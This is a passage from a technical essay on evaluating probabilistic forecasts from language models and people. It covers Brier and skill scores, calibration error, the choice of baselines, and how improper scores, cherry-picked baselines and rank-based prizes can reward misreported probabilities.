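| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −0.96 | −0.48 |

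Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score because Gemini answers more questions correctly, while Opus's confidence is more informative. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, performed best when each participant was measured against a baseline of their own accuracy.

Five models did worse than the guesser, but the guesser's results are easy to forecast because its answers are usually wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence would score 0.24, worse than the guesser, despite being perfectly calibrated and far more accurate. Two of the five, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than a constant forecast equal to their own accuracy.

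Even that baseline is fairly easy to beat here. A quarter of the questions are deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Suppose a model gets every mathematics question right and guesses on an equal number of unknowable ones. If it gave 100% confidence on the mathematics questions and 25% on the unknowable ones, it would have a skill score of 0.60 against its overall accuracy, just for recognising the type of question. This is the two-islands problem again, and using a separate accuracy for each type of question as the baseline would solve it.

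The way evaluators ask for confidence can matter as much as the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 99 trivia questions, of which it got 91% right. Confidence stated along with the answer had a Brier score of 0.042. Asking afterwards for the probability that the answer was true gave a score of 0.132. Both methods beat a constant forecast of 50%, with skill scores of 0.83 and 0.47. Against a constant forecast of 91%, the model's own accuracy, the skill scores are 0.49 and −0.60. The second method still separated right answers from wrong ones well (its AUROC was 0.92), but its average confidence of 78% was much too low. These figures are imprecise because the model gave only nine wrong answers.

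Models can instead be overconfident on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, which gives a skill score of −0.40 relative to a constant forecast of 50% and about −2.8 relative to a constant forecast of its own success rate.

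The AUROC was 0.71, so the probabilities contained some information about which problems the model would solve. Replacing each probability with the actual success rate in its band, using the study's five bands, would have raised skill to about 0.11, but part of that would be luck because there were only nine successes. The request may also have inflated the probabilities, because a model told to supply 100 problems it had at least a 50% chance of solving might do so even if it couldn't find that many.

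An evaluator also has to know which event a stated probability refers to. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 on Kalshi questions, and concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2's accuracy and F1 scores imply that it answered "no" to about 230 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a probability above 50% on 299 of them. It was probably stating confidence in its own answer, which the evaluation scored as the probability of "yes". If so, a "no" with 95% confidence counted as a 95% forecast of "yes". GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, so its ECE could be as low as 0.15 when its confidence is scored against its own answers.

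### Other models' confidence as the baseline

A model's confidence can predict its performance better than its average accuracy does simply because it reflects which questions are hard for everybody. A stricter baseline is the confidence of other models. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected confidence judgments from 20 models on six benchmarks and tested whether differences in confidence between models on a question matched differences in their performance. It found no significant evidence of this in any area it tested. On factual questions, a single factor shared by all the models explained most of the variation in confidence. A model's confidence may therefore indicate how hard a question is but not which model should answer it.

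On some tasks, a model's confidence isn't even a guide to difficulty. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six models' guesses about authors' ages, found that for five of them confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. Average confidence still differed reliably between models, so the confidence of a guess mainly indicated which model had made it.

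### Matching models on accuracy

Some researchers try to remove the influence of accuracy altogether. If two models always report 100% confidence, each model's ECE equals its error rate, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to this in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, because both models report confidence in the same way. Across 40 comparisons between two models, the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in accuracy.

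The researchers propose three remedies. The first reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. The second keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The third has both models judge the same pool of candidate answers. The remedies changed which model was better calibrated in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, and up to 65% of those between models with and without extended reasoning, depending on the remedy and how the researchers obtained the confidence levels.

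The first two remedies can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, because they select or weight answers by whether they were right. Reweighting model A to an accuracy of 60% gives it an ECE of 0.30, because its confidence is still 90%, while model B's ECE stays at zero. If we instead keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and their errors are unrelated, B's answers with 30% confidence are right 79% of the time, because most of its wrong answers have dropped out. B's ECE is then 0.21 and A's is 0.03. Reweighting therefore makes B look better calibrated and keeping only matching results makes A look better calibrated, although both models are perfectly calibrated.

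The third remedy avoids this problem because both models then forecast the same events and share a base rate. But it measures how well a model judges answers in general, which may differ from how well the model judges its own.

One argument for leaving the ECE unadjusted is also that a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time is better calibrated than one that is equally confident but right only 60% of the time. However, the first model's lower ECE does not show that it has greater self-knowledge.

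### Better calibrated than the market

In Prophet Arena, the models and the market forecast the same events, so their base rates are the same. Yang and colleagues report that all five of the models they selected were better calibrated than the Kalshi price:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
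| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |

In the full list of 23 model versions, 18 had a lower ECE than the market but only two ranked above it on the Brier score, neither by more than the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout is the clearest case of the difference between the two measures. It was slightly better calibrated than the market but much less accurate, which suggests that it was worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. (The comparison is rough, because the ECE weights every market equally and the Brier score weights every event equally.)

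The result does suggest that the models' probabilities were a little safer to take at face value than prices were, which can matter to someone who bets heavily on them. Yang and colleagues describe a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is very rarely wrong. A gambler who stakes everything on each forecast will eventually lose it all, even though the forecaster has an excellent Brier score. Changing the forecasts to 1% and 99%, for example, would fix this problem, but no such correction can add missing resolution.

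The models had access to the market's prices, so they could have improved on its calibration by correcting a general bias in those prices, without having any information the traders lacked. Despite their better calibration, every model lost money on average.

The lead may also be partly chance, since the ECEs have no confidence intervals. On a random subset of 100 events, Grok 4's ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.117, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.067 to 0.036, which moved Gemini from last of the five models to second.

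### Bins and sample size

Small samples can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose such a forecaster makes 200 forecasts, with 20 in each of ten bins. The observed frequencies will differ slightly from the forecasts by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because the ECE uses their absolute values. The expected ECE is about 0.07 with 200 forecasts, 0.02 with 2,000, and 0.007 with 20,000.

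The bias favours forecasters who give the same probability every time. Someone who always says 70%, when the true rate is 70%, puts all 200 forecasts in one bin and has an expected ECE of only 0.026. An evaluator who ranked forecasters by ECE would usually place this uninformative forecaster above the informative one.

ConfidenceBench used ten bins and 200 questions per run. The best ECEs were 0.053 for the human volunteer, 0.067 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for Opus 4.6. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could get ECEs of about this size by chance. The noise would be smaller for a model that mostly states confidence near 100%, but differences this small still mean little. The benchmark averages the ECEs of three runs, which makes them steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

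The problem also affects related measures. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) created artificial tasks for which they could calculate the exact probabilities. A measure of the largest calibration gap in any subgroup was above zero even for those exact probabilities.

Wider bins reduce noise but can hide real errors. If events forecast at 81% happen 89% of the time and equally many events forecast at 89% happen 81% of the time, the errors cancel in a bin from 80% to 90%. Two narrower bins would show an ECE of 0.08. Binning also makes Murphy's decomposition inexact. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which compares the confidence that reasoning models state with estimates taken from their internal activity, used ten bins. For stated confidence, the decomposition missed the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 because forecasts in the same bin differed.

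A useful baseline for the ECE is therefore the value that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get with the same stated probabilities. The evaluator can simulate outcomes from those probabilities many times and see how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. Khaitan and colleagues did a similar calculation for the number of conjectures solved. If the stated probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would have been about $10^{-24}$. Some of the problems had related proofs, so the outcomes weren't independent, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

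### Testing for equal calibration

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) develops a test of whether the difference between two forecasters' calibration errors is larger than chance would explain. Instead of using bins, the test fits a straight line for each forecaster that predicts outcomes from forecasts, then uses the line to recalibrate the forecasts. For the forecaster who said 0% when the true chance of rain was 10% and 100% when it was 50%, the line is $0.1+0.4p$, which turns the forecasts into the true chances.

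Dimitriadis and Puke, like Siegert, measure miscalibration by how much recalibration improves the score. They measure discrimination (Murphy's resolution) by how far the recalibrated forecasts beat a baseline, here the best constant forecast. The baseline's score cancels when the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's discrimination from another's. For each component, the tests compare the difference between the two forecasters with the standard error of that difference. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, its estimated miscalibration doesn't follow the usual bell curve, because the estimate can't fall below zero. The tests adjust for this, but the adjustment can make them cautious, so they may miss small differences.

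The analysis fits a straight line because more flexible methods tend to fit noise in the data, which exaggerates miscalibration. The line detects general overconfidence, but it could miss a forecaster who is miscalibrated only in the middle of the probability range. Adding curved terms would help detect this, but the model would also fit more noise.

Their financial example illustrates why a comparison can be more useful than a test against perfection. They examined two models' daily forecasts of how much a US stock index future would vary:

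| Model | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value for perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 0.001 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 0.991 |

A regulator who accepted only models that passed the calibration test would reject HAR, even though it was much more accurate. HAR's miscalibration was statistically significant but much smaller than its advantage in discrimination.

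The tests can also detect differences that overall scores hide. Professional forecasters usually score better than consumers when predicting US inflation, but the difference is typically not significant. Dimitriadis and Puke found that the two groups were similarly calibrated but that the professionals were significantly better at discrimination.

These tests would suit Prophet Arena if the evaluator accounted for dependence between markets on the same event. They don't directly apply to models' confidence in their own answers, because they assume both forecasters predict the same outcomes. The best constant forecasts for models A and B score 0.09 and 0.24, so these scores no longer cancel when one model's discrimination is subtracted from the other's. The evaluator could have both models judge the same answers, or resample the questions many times and recompute each model's skill against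 its own accuracy.

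## How a baseline can be gamed

Both the evaluator who chooses a baseline and the forecaster scored against it can game it. An evaluator can make the same forecasts look better by comparing them with a different baseline. A forecaster can misreport their beliefs, answer only certain questions, or copy someone else's forecasts.

### A flattering baseline

The table below shows how four choices by an evaluator change a headline number. The first three rows use worked examples from earlier sections, and the last uses Dominus's figures for copying ForecastBench's market prices.

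| Evaluator's choice | Headline | With the stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence alone, instead of a mix of persistence and the average | Skill of 0.29 | Skill of 0.05 |
| An answer range of 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100 | 161 points | 46 points |
| One pooled base rate for two islands with different climates | Skill of 0.64 | Skill of 0 |
| A price ten days older than the one the forecaster copied | Skill of 0.09 | Skill of 0 |

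All of this can happen in good faith. Hamill and Juras described how the island effect can mislead careful researchers, and an evaluator may use the older price because it is the only one available.

An evaluator always has some room to choose, because forecasts that are equally ignorant get different scores. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a weather model has a Brier score of 0.24:

| Baseline | Its expected Brier score | The model's skill |
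|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Always 0% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A random probability each day | 0.33 | 0.28 |

None of these baselines contains any information about a particular day, but Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score can treat them all alike if it is an average over separate questions. With a proper score, the expected result must get worse as a constant forecast moves away from the true 30%.

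They suggest calling a system skilful only if it beats the best possible unskilled forecast. The model in the table would fail this test.

### Reporting the best of several baselines

An evaluator who tries several baselines and reports only the most favourable comparison can find skill where there is none. Suppose that a system and ten baselines are all equally accurate in the long run, and that each one's average score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The system's lead over the baseline that happens to do worst will average about 0.015. In about a quarter of such evaluations, the lead will pass a one-sided significance test that should give a false positive only 5% of the time.

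A reader needs to see all ten comparisons to discount a single win. Showing only one is more misleading when the baselines differ in quality, as they usually do. In *Mind the Baseline*, 93% of the models showed skill against one particular baseline out of the ten for influenza.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how far selection can go in a closely related case. The paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, concerns the choice of datasets, not baselines. It tested thirteen forecasting methods, from simple statistical ones to neural networks, on a collection of standard datasets. For each method, the researchers looked for small groups of datasets on which it ranked well:

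| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could have presented any of six of the thirteen methods as the best. The paper says most studies report four datasets. One of the six methods, a neural network called TCN, could still come first on a well-chosen group of six datasets, although its rank on individual datasets ranged from first to last. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

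These percentages show how much room there is for cherry-picking, not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues use the term even for selections made at random. The analogy with baselines is imperfect, because a new dataset can change the ranking of the methods, whereas a new baseline shared by all of them on the same questions usually changes only how many have skill and how much they have. But in both cases the evaluator searches through many defensible comparisons and publishes a few, and the reader can't see the search.

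The paper also cites a 2009 study of document search, which found that many papers reported significant improvements over weak baselines without exceeding earlier results. It gives a second example from time-series forecasting, where Transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) had consistently beaten the usual baselines. Other researchers then tried a one-layer linear model, which did better than the Transformers on several datasets.

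### When a skill score stops being proper

Forecasters usually can't choose the baseline, but they can adapt their forecasts to the formula. This doesn't improve their expected score if the divisor in the skill score is a fixed number. If the divisor depends on the outcomes, the same error lowers the score more when the divisor is small. Forecasters can then raise their expected score by shifting their reported probabilities towards the outcomes that make the divisor small.

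Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They credit Allan Murphy with showing in 1973 that, under the Brier skill score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is proper in general.

With few forecasts, the benefit can be large. Take three independent events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and measure skill against the frequency in the sample. If all three events turn out alike, the sample frequency is a perfect forecast and the formula divides by zero, so the evaluator sets the skill score to zero. The forecaster knows the true probabilities and gives the same report for each event:

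| Events that happen | Probability | Skill when reporting 90% | Skill when reporting 63.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24.3% | −0.245 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 2.7% | −1.445 | −0.405 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected skill | | −0.099 | −0.012 |

The report affects the score only when the outcomes are mixed. The divisor is then 2/9 whether one event happens or two, so the forecaster should report the probability of an event given that the outcomes are mixed:

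$$\frac{0.243\times\frac23+0.027\times\frac13}{0.243+0.027}\approx 0.633.$$

Giving the all-alike cases a different fixed score wouldn't change this answer. The honest report has a much better ordinary Brier score, at 0.09 compared with 0.161 (lower is better).

With ten events, the best report is 86.7%. With twenty, it is 91.1%, slightly above the true 90%, because the events are now less likely to all turn out the same way, and the divisor is smallest when nearly every event happens. With a hundred, it is about 90.9%, and it gets closer to 90% as the number of events grows.

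Fixing the baseline's forecast in advance doesn't fully solve the problem, because the score of that forecast can still depend on what happens. Suppose the baseline for the same three events is a constant 90%, chosen from earlier data. Its Brier score is 0.01 if all three events happen and 0.277 if one doesn't. Because a divisor of 0.01 magnifies any error so much, the best report is 99.6%:

| Divisor | Best report |
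|---|---|
| 0.09, the long-run score of a 90% forecast | 90% |
| 0.25, the score of a constant 50% | 90% |
| The score of the sample frequency | 63.3% |
| The actual score of a constant 90% on these three events | 99.6% |

In the last row, honest forecasts match the baseline and earn a skill score of zero. Exaggerated forecasts earn 0.67 on average, although they contain no extra information. Jolliffe and Stephenson are referring to the case in the first row when they call a skill score with an outside base rate proper. Here too, the distortion shrinks as the number of events grows, provided the evaluator averages the scores before dividing.

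This matters even if the language model doesn't understand the formula. Wheatcroft points out that tuning a model's parameters to an improper score can lead to the wrong values. Developers who choose prompts or training settings by their skill scores on a small test set could therefore unintentionally produce an overconfident model.

### The Brier Index

The Brier Index, ForecastBench's main measure, has a milder version of the same fault because it uses the square root of the average Brier score. On 5 March 2026, after two readers objected, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew their claim that the index is strictly proper.

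On a single question about an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast has an expected index of 58, and a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. With more questions the incentive weakens. If every event has a 70% chance and all are independent, the best report works out as follows:

| Questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 72% |

The average Brier score over many questions is nearly certain in advance, so the forecasts that minimize the average also minimize its square root. This depends on the questions being reasonably independent. Fifty questions about one election could behave more like two or three. ForecastBench evaluates each model on hundreds of questions from many fields, so its forecasters have little to gain from gaming the score.

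The correction did not change the leaderboard's ranking because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before converting the result, and that conversion preserves the order. Converting each question's score separately would have ranked the models by average absolute error, which can give a different order. For example, if seven of ten events happen, forecasting 70% for every event gives a Brier score of 0.21 and an average absolute error of 0.42. Forecasting 100% for every event gives 0.30 on both measures, which is a worse Brier score but a better absolute error.

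### Choosing questions and copying forecasts

A proper score encourages honest answers but doesn't affect which questions people answer. On Metaculus, a well-calibrated forecaster can expect a Baseline score of about 92 on a yes-or-no question when they are 99% sure of the answer, but only 3 when they are 60% sure. Someone who answers only the obvious questions will have a high average while reporting their beliefs honestly.

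A market baseline removes most of the reward for answering obvious questions, because the market price is usually right about them too. It instead rewards forecasters for answering questions where the price is inaccurate. Suppose the price is 20 percentage points off on one question in ten and exactly right on the rest, and two forecasters know all the true probabilities. The one who answers every question beats the market's Brier score by an average of 0.004, while the one who answers only the mispriced questions beats it by an average of 0.04.

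This is partly legitimate, since successful traders also find mispriced questions. But the second forecaster doesn't know ten times as much as the first. If every skipped question counts as an edge of zero, both forecasters score 0.004. Zero is fair because anyone could have copied the price and earned zero.

A forecaster can score well by copying a public forecast when the baseline is much weaker than that forecast. On the 64 AI questions that Metaculus analysed, repeating the community forecast would have produced a skill score of 0.17 against a constant forecast of 50%, and zero against the community forecast itself. On ForecastBench's market questions, copying the market price would have beaten most of the leaderboard. Metaculus hides the community forecast for a time after a question opens, which limits copying somewhat.

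No scoring rule can prevent forecasters from copying a public forecast, because the copied number may be their sincere best estimate. In that case, a proper score encourages them to report it. An evaluator who wants to reward original information has to use the public forecast as the baseline or hide it from the forecasters.

### Contests that reward rank

A prize for first place can make honesty a poor strategy even if the contest uses a proper score. Suppose ten people forecast an event that has a 70% chance of happening, and nine of them say 70%. If the tenth also says 70%, everyone ties and each has a 10% chance of winning the prize. If the tenth says 71%, they win outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

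If the other nine forecasters instead all said 100%, the tenth could say 99% and win whenever the event didn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The best report therefore depends on what everyone else says, so forecasters have a reason to predict their rivals instead of the event. Adding more questions reduces the role of luck, but a forecaster who is behind near the end still has a reason to gamble.

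Metaculus's peer score doesn't cause this problem by itself, because it subtracts other people's scores from the forecaster's own, and the forecaster's reports can't change other people's scores. A prize for the highest total brings the problem back, because a narrow win earns the same prize as a large one.

One solution is to award the prize by lottery. With $n$ forecasters whose Brier scores are $S_1,\dots,S_n$, give forecaster $i$ a winning probability of

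$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S_j-S_i\right).$$

The probabilities of winning add up to 1, and each person's chance falls linearly as their Brier score rises, so honest reports are best. But skill hardly affects who wins. In a contest with ten people, someone whose score is 0.02 better than the average of the others has a 10.2% chance of the prize.

Leaderboards for AI systems also reward rank, and developers can enter several versions of a system. The calculation for ten baselines then applies in reverse. If ten versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the top-ranked one will look better than it is by about one and a half standard errors on average.

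### Incentives under Cooke's weights

In Cooke's Classical Model, experts compete for weight in the combined forecast instead of prizes. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether these weights give experts a positive incentive to report their beliefs honestly for each variable. An example shows why they might not.

Suppose an expert's uncertainty about each of 20 seed questions follows a bell curve, and the uniform background extends ten standard deviations on either side of the expert's best guess. An honest expert puts the 5% and 95% quantiles 1.645 standard deviations from the median. On average, two of the 20 answers will fall outside the ranges between these quantiles, but the number varies by chance, and the calibration score drops when it is zero or five.

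A strategic expert can remove most of the luck. On 18 questions, they put the outer quantiles three standard deviations from the median, so that the answers almost never fall outside. On the other two, they miss on purpose, placing one range far too high and the other far too low. Nearly every time, this leaves exactly one answer in each outer bin, as perfect calibration requires. Making the two bad ranges extremely narrow also raises informativeness:

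| Strategy | Average calibration score | Informativeness | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ranges | 0.43 | 1.32 | 0.57 |
| Two deliberate misses, ranges of normal width | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Two deliberate misses, ranges 0.002 standard deviations wide | 0.81 | 1.51 | 1.22 |

The strategic expert misstates their beliefs on all 20 questions and gets up to twice the honest expert's weight (before any cut-off). The model then applies that weight to the questions of interest, whose answers nobody can check yet. An analyst would probably notice the very narrow ranges but could easily miss the version with normal widths. The strategy takes some statistical knowledge, but Hanea and Nane recommend a briefing document that explains how the analyst will evaluate the answers, so an expert with that knowledge would also have the information to use it.

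Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that rewarding individual answers and producing accurate, informative combinations are "quite different" goals. Cooke illustrates this with two people who forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days. Both use each of ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, 100 times. For the first, the observed frequencies match the forecasts exactly. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.083 compared with 0.168.

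The example shows that a proper score can favour a miscalibrated forecaster. It is less convincing as a criticism of the score, because the second forecaster distinguished every wet day from every dry one, and most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer those forecasts. The example also doesn't resolve the question about honesty.

Nane and Cooke (2024) give a fuller defence in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Their formula for the weights, which includes the cut-off, is strictly proper in the limit of many questions, but only for the average probabilities over a whole set of questions, not for each answer. This doesn't rule out the strategy above, because the strategic expert's answers fall into the four bins with the right average probabilities even though the individual ranges are dishonest.

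They also argue that an honest forecast isn't necessarily a good one. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads should make anyone doubt the forecasts. Cooke's calibration test would detect the poor calibration in the second case.

The practical argument for the method is that the weights seem to work. Cooke divided the seed questions of 13 studies into halves, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. The weighted combination beat an equally weighted one in 20 of 26 tests. Cooke gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins, and the probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%. Clemen left out one question at a time instead, and found that the weighted combination won in 9 of 14 studies.

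Cooke's result is some evidence that misreporting hasn't ruined the method in practice. But the tests judged the combinations by the product of calibration and informativeness, the same quantity the weights are based on, and they can't show whether any of the experts were honest. An analyst worried about incentives could also score the experts on each question with a proper scoring rule, and look closely at anyone whose two results conflict.

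### Defences and their gaps

The EPIFORGE guidelines, a checklist for publishing epidemic forecasts, cover the choice of baseline. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) drew them up with a panel of 46 modellers and users of forecasts in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. Under item 12, researchers should compare their results with a benchmark where possible and justify the choice. If a published model has already done significantly better than simple ones, they should compare against that model as far as possible. Under item 13, they should justify how far ahead they forecast. This matters because a system that looks weak against persistence at one day can look strong at ten.

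The checklist is a reporting standard, so it doesn't require researchers to choose the baseline before seeing the results, and they can write a plausible justification afterwards. Registering the baseline in advance, as the study of COVID-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland did, prevents this. But researchers can still register a baseline that they know their system beats on past data. Bad luck can also make a reasonable baseline too easy to beat, as when an unusually quiet season for Australian electricity prices gave the forecasting model a 16% lead over climatology. Pollett and colleagues note that a new disease may have no suitable benchmark.

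Reporting several baselines makes it harder to hide an unfavourable comparison, although a developer can still quote only the largest improvement in a press release. The extra baselines help only if at least one is strong, since beating five weak baselines shows little more than beating one. The most useful additions are the best constant forecast and the best forecast publicly available at the time.

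Printing the raw scores alongside the skill scores lets readers calculate skill against any baseline in the table. Jolliffe and Stephenson mention the more radical option of giving only the raw scores and never using the word "skill". That would prevent exaggerated claims of skill, but readers couldn't judge how hard the questions were. Publishing every forecast and outcome would let critics add baselines that the evaluator left out.

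Using score differences instead of ratios restores the incentive to report honestly. The baseline's score may depend on the outcomes, but the forecaster's report can't change it, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best. In the three-event example, the best report is 90% with any of the baselines. Differences don't fix a weak baseline, and forecasters can still raise their average difference by choosing which questions to answer or by copying.

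A common set of questions stops forecasters from picking the easy or mispriced ones. Such a set is hard to arrange for systems released years apart, and the evaluator still chooses it. Roque and colleagues gave all thirteen methods the same datasets in every comparison, yet nearly half of the methods could be made to rank first just by choosing which datasets to include. An evaluator could reduce this risk by drawing questions at random from a list published beforehand, although someone must still decide what goes on the list.
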